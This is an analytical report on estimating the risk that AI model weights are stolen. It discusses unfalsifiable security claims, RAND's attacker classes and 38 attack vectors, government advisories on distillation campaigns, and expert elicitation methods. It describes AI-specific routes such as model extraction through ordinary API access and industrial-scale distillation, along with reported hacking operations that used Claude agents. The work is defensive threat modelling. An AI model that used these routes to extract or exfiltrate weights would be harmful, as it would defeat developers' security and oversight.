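
If a record of no known thefts is compatible with almost any number of actual thefts, a security team could use it to justify almost any budget. Herley (2016) makes this objection in general form in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A break-in proves that a system is insecure, but a period without one cannot prove that it is secure, because an attack may still come. So nobody can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not show that longer passwords are unnecessary.

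Herley argues that defences therefore accumulate. New attacks justify adding measures, but no observation justifies removing one, and there is no objective way to rank them. Memorising a different random password for each of 100 accounts, as the usual advice requires, would take as much memory as learning 1,362 decimal places of pi. The waste is worst when a measure imposes a recurring burden, as many do at an AI developer, where access restrictions can slow research every day.

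Weight theft is a harder case than Herley's because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, so one break-in can refute the claim that a system's defences are sufficient. Without a known theft, neither "our defences are good enough" nor "we need more of them" can be refuted, so Herley's objection applies to both claims.

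By Bayes' rule, the absence of known thefts cannot raise the probability of a theft, so anyone who thinks that probability is high needs positive grounds, such as the testimony about unpublished state attacks that RAND collected. Claims about theft should also be testable. Herley accepts that a security claim becomes testable once it includes a time limit or states the conditions under which a measure should make a difference. "A capable state will steal the weights eventually" has no time limit, so no evidence could refute it. But suppose someone claims that each leading developer suffers 0.5 thefts a year, and that one theft in ten becomes public within five years. Ten developers would then suffer 25 thefts in five years, and about 2.5 of those should become public within five years of happening. If the claim were true, there would be only an 8% chance that none became public, so that result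 would cast doubt on the claim.

Other results could also count against hidden thefts. If security teams caught most staged intrusions, the planner would have reason to raise q and treat the absence of known thefts as stronger evidence that none occurred. Investigators might search old logs at every leading developer, using methods that had uncovered patient intruders elsewhere, and find nothing. A foreign agency's archive might describe hundreds of stolen industrial secrets but no stolen model weights.

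This reply works less well for the most capable states. Someone whose prediction of 2.5 public thefts has failed can lower q from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the chance of seeing none to 78%. Good results against staged intrusions would not rule out the lower value, because the testers may be less skilled than the intruders who matter most. Archives that might test it can take decades to open. Planners also cannot simply compare developers that adopt a defence with those that don't. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting the benefit of a countermeasure would probably take millions of users and several years. There are far too few leading AI developers for such a comparison. Planners can at least write down their values of q and λ in advance, along with the results that would change them, so that others can see when they adjust the values to explain away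 a failed prediction.

### Borrowing a rate from another industry

A planner with no thefts to count can start from the experience of a similar industry, such as chip design or aerospace. Winkler and colleagues did the same for the contrast agent, starting from the old agent's rate of 0.15% and allowing a 5% chance that the new one was more than five times as risky. After the 167 patients had no reaction, their estimate fell to 0.022%, far below the upper bound of 1.8%.

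The old agent had a long record of use. Records of industrial theft are much less complete, and famous cases don't show how often it happens. RAND names Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. These cases show that such breaches happen, but RAND chose these organisations because they had been breached. Estimating a rate would also require counting the comparable organisations that weren't.

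Even a proper count would include only the thefts that became known. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance on drug safety advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, for much the same reason. As an invented example, if 100 companies in another industry had 20 known thefts of their most valuable files in ten years, the known rate would be 2% per company per year. If between a tenth and a half of thefts became known, the true rate would be between 4% and 20%.

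The planner must assume that AI developers are about as attractive to thieves and as well defended as those companies. The rate for AI developers could be higher, because stolen weights are ready to use, whereas a stolen aircraft design still needs a factory. But it could also be lower, because a file of several terabytes is harder to move unnoticed than a set of drawings. If the planner allows for AI developers being robbed up to five times as often as those companies, the range becomes 4% to 100%.

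The absence of known thefts does little to narrow that range. Suppose the planner starts with 10% a year, weighted as one theft in ten developer-years. If every theft became public, 20 developer-years without a known theft would lower the estimate to one in 30, or 3.3% a year. If each theft has only a 10% chance of becoming public (q = 0.1), those 20 years count as two, and the estimate falls only to one in 12, or 8.3%. In that case, the choice of industry affects the estimate much more than the clean record does.

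## Sorting attackers by capacity and listing their routes

Even with an accurate rate of theft, a developer would not know what to defend against. A foreign intelligence service and an amateur with a downloaded hacking tool may both want the weights, but they can try different routes, and a measure that stops the amateur may do little against the intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacking operations into five classes and listed 38 routes to the weights.

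### Five classes of operation

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a hypothetical team, and an operation belongs to the lowest class whose team is at least roughly as capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | What the team has at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
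| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, insider | Usually one person, with less expertise | Not stated | Far less than $1 million | Access to sensitive systems |
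| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and a state's power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same powers, with infrastructure built over decades |

The budgets cover only the operation. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 each. Most of that would go on wages, so the tools have to come from what the state already owns.

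The classes describe operations rather than groups because one group can put very different amounts of effort into different targets. An experienced hacker who tries one attack on thousands of random addresses is running an OC1 operation, and a capable group on a low-priority job may be running an OC2 one. RAND thinks the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations those states care about most. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular model would be among China's top few targets than whether China is an OC5 attacker. The answer can change as the model improves, even if China's hacking ability stays the same.

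Not every paper that borrows RAND's scale uses it the way RAND does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC1 to OC3 to describe types of criminal, from an amateur running email scams to a ransomware gang. Its OC2 also covers up to three people, while RAND's covers one, so OC2 may refer to slightly different attackers in different documents.

Each class is defined to have all the powers of the classes below it. This makes the scale convenient for policy, because a developer that can withstand OC3 can also withstand OC1 and OC2, and developers can be required to withstand higher classes as models become more dangerous. The single scale required RAND to combine money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access, which do not always rise together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates two of these,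 treating infrastructure as what attackers already control and money as what they could acquire. It estimates that the 1995 sarin attack by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo cost $69 million. That is more than an OC4 budget, but the sect lacked a state's legal cover and wiretaps, and RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3. For such cases, RAND advises picking the class that fits best and then adjusting the defences where the attacker differs from it.

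### An insider, a home government and a small team with AI

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who uploaded confidential files for about a year, needed no team and hardly any money. Judged by staff and budget, his theft belongs in OC1. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because of their access. It groups them with crime syndicates that have ten professionals and no access because defending against either costs about the same. The defences overlap only partly, so a company that has prepared for syndicates may still be exposed to its own staff, and RAND's level of protection for OC3 requires both sets of measures. Each class also includes the capabilities of the classes below it, so anyone planning for OC4 should assume that the state has an insider too.

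A government acting on its own soil fits the scale less well. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights secretly, and RAND warns that developers will find defence much harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Such a government may not need to hide from the developer. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A government could also get access through a court order. A developer might withstand every foreign OC5 operation and still have to hand over the weights, so it makes sense to give the home government its own column in the threat model. A developer that runs its model in data centres abroad also needs a column for each host country.

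The classes also assume that a large operation needs many skilled people, and AI has weakened that link. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used its Claude models. They included:

- a Russian-speaking espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it
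- a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, which targeted about fifty organisations and kept AI agents searching for software flaws while the operators were away
- criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective, one of whose intrusions went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours
- a lone activist, who broke into at least four websites through a flaw that nobody had documented.

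Anthropic concludes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators had for decades treated sophistication as a sign of a state. Anthropic says they no longer can, so a planner should be wary of inferring an attacker's class from how sophisticated a past intrusion looked.

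RAND's definitions can partly account for attackers' use of AI. They compare an operation with a team of a certain ability, so two students who use AI to do the work of ten professionals are running an OC3 operation. But the ten professionals can use AI too. If the benchmark is ten professionals in 2024, many more people can now reach OC3. If it is ten professionals in 2026, OC3 operations have become more dangerous, and defences designed for the 2024 level may be too weak. Planners who use the scale should say which year's professionals they mean.

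The budget column is also out of date. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that AI succeeds at more hacking tasks when it can use more tokens. Attackers can therefore buy some of the labour they used to have to recruit. Some attackers do not pay for the tokens, though; the activist in Anthropic's report ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys.

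There is less evidence that AI lifts small groups to OC4. AI does not give them legal cover, intercepted phone lines or agents placed in a company years earlier. The strongest sign that it is bringing them closer to OC4 is the Chinese-speaking group's output of zero-days, because RAND treats a large stock of them as a mark of states. Anthropic reports that one of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month, and that the group confirmed several flaws in another product in its own laboratory.

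Anthropic picked these cases because they were its most notable, and it cannot compare them with what the same people would have done without AI. It also sees only attackers who use its models, so it would miss a group running an open-weight model on private machines. In the case closest to weight theft, a Russian-speaking criminal tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and stole some customers' API keys, but never got into Anthropic's own systems.

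### Nine categories of route

RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. For each category, the table gives the number of vectors, one of RAND's examples, and a lesson for defenders.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw whose fix had been available for over two years | Old software on a private device can endanger the company |
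| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | In 2022 an intruder deceived Uber's way past both passwords and a login app | Physical security keys resist deception better than codes and apps |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed Iranians' Google accounts | A developer's locks may depend on another company's secrets |
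| Bypassing the security system | 3 | A thief took a laptop holding copies of records on 17.5 million US veterans and military personnel | Every copy needs the same protection, so there should be few |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Researchers extracted one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access | The public service can itself leak weights |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach networks with no internet connection | Disconnecting a network lowers the risk without removing it |
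| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Criminals posing as night cleaners put recording devices on computers at a London bank | Service staff belong in the threat model |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Intruders reached the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor | Suppliers that have nothing to do with AI also need checking |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited for her political views, spied inside US intelligence for over a decade | Looking for employees with debts will miss spies who don't want money |

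One expert told RAND that networks for classified information, which are supposed to be isolated, make unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year. A developer that disconnects the machines holding its weights therefore still has to test that they stay disconnected. Spies who recruit employees can pose as anyone. An employee who would report an approach from a foreign government might help someone who claims to be campaigning for more openness about AI, and training that warns only about foreign agents doesn't cover this.

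Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that some categories group attack vectors by target, and others by method or by the access an attacker needs. Real attacks can also fall into more than one category. RAND cites the Target breach under both supply chains and credentials. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly relied on a contractor's credentials and on details from a breach at a vendor, so that incident also fits two categories.

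The number of vectors in a category is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Physical access has more than twice as many vectors as supply chains, but one of the physical vectors is a military takeover. The categories are more useful for finding gaps in a company's defences. A company with excellent software security may still lose its model because a researcher forgot to delete a copy left over from training.

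A list made for weights also needs changes before it can be used for other secrets. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to training methods, they kept the nine categories but dropped distillation and ended up with 44 vectors. The nontrivial access category grew from three vectors to nine, since someone can steal a method by overhearing a conversation or photographing a screen.

### How a secret method gets onto the list

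RAND gathered candidate vectors from published sources and from the experts it interviewed, then looked for evidence that each had worked against real systems. It admitted a vector on any one of three grounds:

- RAND could find evidence that attackers had used it successfully.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was nascent but likely.
- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although the evidence was not public.

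The great majority qualified on the first ground. The second mattered mainly for AI-specific vectors, which are too new to have much history, and the third for a few advanced methods used by states.

Past cases give good reason to accept testimony about secret methods. The United States has known since the Second World War that electronic equipment gives off signals that eavesdroppers can use to recover information, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it, but academics didn't discover it until the late 1980s. Anyone listing attacks in 1980 from public evidence alone would have missed both, but a few well-placed witnesses could have supplied them. A deliberate weakness in the encryption of police radios stayed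 secret from 1995 to 2023.

These examples are somewhat one-sided because they include only secrets that turned out to be true. Nobody keeps a comparable record of secret methods that officials believed in but that never existed. A reader of RAND's list cannot tell whether a witness saw an operation, read a report about it or heard a rumour. If two witnesses attended the same briefing, their agreement adds little evidence. RAND's summary of the 38 vectors also does not show which criterion for inclusion each one met, so readers have to infer it from the examples. Those examples vary in strength, and the ones for deliberate weaknesses in encryption include a Russian standard that researchers only suspect was weakened on purpose.

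The second ground required support from a majority of the experts who commented, but RAND set no minimum number, so a vector could qualify with only two of three experts in favour. Experts may also agree that a vector deserves attention while disagreeing about whether it works. RAND's list includes model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers, although experts' views on it ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Including it seems right, since researchers have already extracted part of some models, but its inclusion does not mean experts have settled that someone could extract a whole one.

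Unverifiable testimony is a good reason to put a method on a list of things to examine, but a weaker reason to buy an expensive defence. Suppose the company from the first section, which would lose $20 million if someone stole its model, hears testimony about a secret method. There is a 20% chance that the witnesses are right, and if they are, leaving the route open adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of theft. The expected loss is 20% of 1% of $20 million, or $40,000 a year. That would justify spending $10,000 to check whether the company is exposed, but not $1 million on new hardware. Testimony is weaker still as evidence of how often attackers use the method, which the admission rule does not address.

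Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used a five-part test. To qualify, a vector had to:

1. directly help an attacker obtain the secret
2. be feasible, with or without evidence of real use
3. require security measures that other vectors do not
4. differ from RAND's earlier vectors or need changes to apply to training methods
5. be something that security professionals could clearly tell apart from the rest.

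The second condition is looser than RAND's original rule because it does not require several witnesses. But the third makes the list easier to check, because a reader who cannot find out whether a secret attack happened can still judge whether it would require a new defence. If the company's existing measures would stop the attack, it matters much less whether the testimony is true.

### What other catalogues are good for

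Security teams already had well-known lists of attack techniques. The US non-profit MITRE maintains two of them, ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI systems. According to Trackr.Live, MITRE's analysts add a technique to ATT&CK only if there is documentation that real attackers have used it.

RAND consulted both catalogues but did not build its list on either. It said it wanted to focus on the theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry a good deal of terminology. Its own list could therefore leave out attacks on AI that are unlikely to help a thief, such as corrupting the training data. The difference in evidence may matter more than these practical reasons to a planner who worries about states, because a catalogue of documented techniques has the same gaps as the public record.

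ATLAS is less strict than ATT&CK about the quality of its evidence and more open about it than RAND. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for a technique's maturity, and MITRE has since added a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The labels correspond only partly to RAND's grounds.

| Evidence for a technique | ATLAS label | RAND's ground for admission |
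|---|---|---|
| An attacker used it in a known incident | Realized | Evidence of real use |
| It worked in an exercise on a realistic system | Demonstrated | None, unless most commenting experts think it likely |
| It worked in research | Feasible | None, unless most commenting experts think it likely |
| Several experts report secret uses | No label | Testimony |

A planner could label each of RAND's 38 vectors as ATLAS does and add a fourth label for testimony. If the budget were later cut, the planner could see which defences were based on public incidents and which on testimony.

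ATT&CK remains the better tool for network security teams. Its entries link each technique to the groups that use it and to the data that would reveal it, so a team can check which documented techniques its monitoring would catch. RAND's list has less of this detail, but it prompts a developer to consider bribery, burglary and attacks by soldiers, which a team monitoring computers might never think about.

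A list of threats can fit every public incident and still be incomplete. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI risks into nine domains and requires documented evidence for each threat. All 133 incidents that Huwyler took from a public database fitted the scheme. But 124 of them fell into three domains, mostly misuse and unreliable answers, which leaves at most nine for the other six domains, including the one that covers model theft. Huwyler suspects that some domains look small because companies do not disclose internal failures. The same is probably true of theft, and if a method of theft never reaches the database, testing the scheme against the database cannot reveal that the method is missing from it.

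### Why distillation is so much better documented

RAND's list includes both distillation and secret theft of the weight file, but nobody has published evidence of weight theft as detailed as the evidence of distillation. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They name twelve models that DeepSeek distilled and list the abilities it was after, such as legal work and writing. They also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5.

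The agencies can be so specific because distillation leaves evidence in the developer's customer accounts, whereas running a stolen copy does not. The advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions whose usage resembles a large company's.

Even so, distillation is hard to spot one account at a time. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's finding that people affiliated with Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 860 a day per account, which might pass for a busy customer running an automated program. Comparing the accounts makes the campaign much easier to see, which is why the agencies want AI developers and cloud companies to share what they find. The agencies also describe a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, so the known campaigns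 are probably an undercount.

A planner who ranked threats by the number of documented cases would put distillation far above theft of the weight file. If they then spent in proportion, they would fund a lot of account monitoring and leave the file almost unguarded. Dismissing distillation because it is easy to see would be just as wrong. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy for developing AI and say it shortens development and cuts costs.

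Moonshot probably did not have Claude Fable 5's weights at the time of the campaigns, because it would have had little reason to collect so many answers from the model if it could have run it itself. An intelligence service could still have had a copy, and might have preferred to let Moonshot keep distilling rather than share the file and risk exposing how it got in.

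## Asking experts how feasible each route is

Few of RAND's 38 attack vectors have enough public cases to calculate how often they succeed. RAND therefore asked experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of operation, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the leading states (OC5). RAND used the resulting 190 scores to help decide which defences belong at which security level, so developers who adopt those levels also rely on the scores.

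### How RAND arrived at its scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Nevo said in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris that the national security experts came from several countries, and that some of the people consulted worked on attack and others on defence.

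RAND produced the scores in four steps:

1. Experts gave first estimates on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. RAND drafted tentative scores, showed them to the experts and asked for corrections.
3. Experts met in workshops, argued about the scores and suggested further changes.
4. RAND settled on one whole number for each vector and class.

The last step involved judgement, because some experts had given ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average.

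RAND overruled experts when the evidence directly contradicted them, such as when someone called a vector infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it several times. This rule is sensible, but it mostly corrects experts who underestimate attackers, because a lack of known successes doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. Even a few known successes don't show whether an attack works 30% or 70% of the time, since nobody knows how many attempts failed. The rule also can't correct mistakes about methods that have never become public.

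Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This saved time, but it makes an expert's silence on a score hard to interpret. Suppose a draft score is 2 and three experts say it should be 4. The best summary of the panel's opinion could be close to 2 if the other 29 agree with the draft, or close to 4 if they know nothing about the vector.

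### What a score measures

Each score stands for a range of chances of success. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The table gives nine of the 38 rows from RAND's 2024 report.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
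| Less secure extra copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, such as a machine's power use or radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs never score above 3 on any vector, while the top-priority operations of leading states score 5 on 20 of the 38.

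The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly RAND's security level 1. If the attack is to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. For a developer with much better security, many of the true probabilities are therefore likely to be lower. This probably applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, since the reviews reported in December 2026 placed them at or just below level 3.

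RAND describes the attacker in two ways. According to the note under its table, a score applies to "a single arbitrary actor" in the class. But according to its longer explanation, which RAND also gave to the experts, the score represents the member of the class most capable of that attack. The difference matters most at OC3, which includes criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees. If the scores follow the longer explanation, the 4 for bribery describes whichever of them is best at it, and a typical hacking gang might deserve a lower score.

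The scores also reflect whether attackers would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. The army of a leading state could presumably seize a data centre, so the 2 for a military takeover at OC5 probably reflects reluctance more than inability, and it could rise quickly if a war broke out.

A score of 1, which RAND describes as "likely infeasible", is easy to misread because it covers chances of success up to 20% and applies to a single operation. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 80%.

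Multiplying the scores along a chain of attacks is also a mistake, because RAND's estimate for each vector already allows for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that must come first. If an intruder has a 50% chance of getting into an office and, once inside, an 80% chance of copying a disk, the probability of copying the disk is 40% on RAND's definition. Multiplying that by 50% again would give 20%, half the true figure.

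RAND meant the scores to describe what was feasible in 2024, and put an asterisk next to vectors that it thought could change very quickly. One of these was distillation, which scored 2 at OC3 and OC4 and 3 at OC5. The campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026 suggest that these scores are now too low, at least for attackers who want only some of a model's abilities.

### Where the experts disagreed

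Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two classes of state operation. They largely agreed about conventional hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting flaws in software. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, spying through people, and routes that need special access to data or networks. They were especially divided about side channels and large stocks of zero-days.

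Nevo says that some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable state operations, while others thought no physically possible defence would. Nevo believes that past breaches clearly refute the first view and that the second seems overstated, because states are known to have wanted certain information and failed to get it. Ruling out both extremes still leaves most of the range open, including whether any defence a company could realistically afford would work.

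The experts disagreed most where there is the least public evidence. Security companies see huge numbers of ordinary attacks, so specialists who disagree about stolen passwords can look at the same data. They probably have no shared data on a foreign intelligence service's stock of zero-days, and one specialist may have seen evidence that another is not allowed to see.

A single score doesn't show this disagreement. The 3 for side channels at OC5 could mean that every expert thought the chance was about even, or that half said 1 and half said 5. If the experts agreed, a developer has a rough estimate to plan with. If they were split, the developer should find out why before deciding whether to buy shielding for its machines.

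Most experts agreed, by contrast, that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were. They also increasingly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. But agreement does not guarantee that a score is accurate. If all the experts rely on the same public record, they may agree because they have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### The 2026 study of training methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for training methods, with 44 vectors and a smaller panel. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by filling in worksheets on their own. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants received definitions and a rating exercise two weeks beforehand, and the workshop's rules barred anyone from attributing comments to individuals, which should have made it easier to speak frankly.

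One chapter of the study says that experts used a scale from 1 to 5, as in 2024, but another says that they gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. If the second description is right, the new scores may not mean the same thing as the 2024 scores. For example, if all 20 experts thought an attack had a 55% chance of working, they might all call it feasible. A scale based on the share of yes answers would then give the attack a 5, while the 2024 probability ranges would give it a 3.

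This makes it hard to interpret one change in the scores. In 2024, compromising code that a company builds into its own software scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. In the newer study, such attacks scored highly for every class of attacker. They may have become easier, since the study cites the low barrier to exploiting open-source software. But training methods are also spread over more machines than weights are, and both the panel and the question had changed. The result is a reason for developers to check their open-source components, but it does not measure how much the danger has grown.

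The panel's opinions also varied with professional background. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing or shielding against radio emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The panel's average rating would therefore shift if the organisers invited more people from either group. Publishing each group's ratings separately would show developers how much a score depended on the mix of experts.

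### Collecting ranges as well as scores

More formal methods try to keep experts from influencing each other too early and to record how unsure they are. The best known is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, then at RAND, published in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of using language models as expert panels, lists Delphi's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity matters because a junior engineer may hesitate to contradict a famous one.

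The IDEA protocol is a modified form of Delphi. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Each expert studies the material alone, makes a first estimate and writes down the reasons.
2. The organisers summarise the estimates, using the median so that outliers count for less, and the group discusses its disagreements.
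3. Each expert makes a second estimate in private, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The group does not have to reach a consensus.

Experts give four numbers for each estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. An expert on side channels might give a range of 5% to 60%, a best guess of 25% and 80% confidence in the range. RAND's scale would reduce this to a 2, and a planner could not tell that the expert considered a value as high as 60% plausible.

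The drawback is the workload. If RAND had asked for four numbers in each of two rounds, every expert would have had to give 1,520 numbers to cover its 190 scores. RAND's looser procedure let people limit their comments to what they knew or disputed, which may be why it could cover so many vectors.

Two recent studies have applied IDEA to crime that uses AI. Both show what happens when a panel has to give probabilities, though neither deals with the theft of weights. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at a criminal group's attempt to create malware, one step of an attack on a large company. They told experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They then described five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from a test called Cybench. For each one, they asked how likely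 the group would be to succeed if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Seven completed the two-hour online workshop, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. The panel put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models available at the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Models have improved a lot since then, so the second range is probably more relevant now.

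The experts worked in two separate groups, which came to quite different conclusions. For the second puzzle, the individual estimates were as follows.

| | First estimates | After discussion | Mean after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 35%, 42% | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 41.5% |
| Group B | 27%, 25.1%, 30% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 27.7% |

Discussion brought estimates closer within each group but left the groups about 14 points apart. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles is little evidence of being able to develop malware. Anyone who had watched only one group would have seen experts converge and might have trusted their answer too much. RAND's workshops could have had the same effect, which is a good reason to run several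 groups separately and compare them.

For the second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. The nine estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack by an OC3 group on a small or medium-sized company. In each of the two rounds, every expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. For each step of the attack, the researchers asked for the chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded. Unlike RAND's scores, these probabilities can be multiplied to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

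The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts, so some of the nine apparently paid little attention to the disagreement. There were also signs of haste or confusion. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability.

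To cover eight more scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different security specialists. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the scenario closest to weight theft, espionage at OC5, the simulated experts concluded that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected harm because AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. The researchers suspect that this result was partly an artefact, because the model often gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

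Simulated experts are also less useful for planning against state attackers because they learned about intrusions mainly from published text. Asking more of them adds opinions but no knowledge of operations that stayed secret.

### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

Neither RAND nor the IDEA studies could check whether their experts were right. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to do so, now known as the classical model. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. The experts who do better on these are then given more weight on the study's actual questions.

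For each test question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values mark off four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the intervals will contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The weight is then calculated as follows:

1. Call the expected shares pᵢ and the shares observed over N questions sᵢ. The gap between them is D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when they match.
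2. The calibration score is C = 1 − F(2ND), where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.
3. The information score, K, measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values.
4. The weight is w = C × K if C reaches a chosen minimum, and zero otherwise. Dividing each weight by the total makes them add up to 100%.

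Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. For the first, the four intervals contain the truth 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as they should, so C is 1. The second is overconfident, with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, which gives a C of about 0.10. Because the model penalises false precision much more heavily than it rewards precision, the first expert gets 83% of the weight and the second only 17%, even if the second's answers are precise enough to have twice the information score.

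This method can mislead when used for state attacks because the test questions have to come from disclosed cases. In the earlier example, a company had ten intruders and found six. The median stay was 14 days for those six and 215 days for all ten. An intelligence officer who knows about hidden operations might answer "100 to 400 days" when asked how long intruders stay. That is right for all ten, but the organisers would mark it wrong because they know only about the six. An analyst who reads the published reports would say about two weeks and be given more weight. The method would then favour people who know the public record, although the aim was to learn about what that record leaves out.

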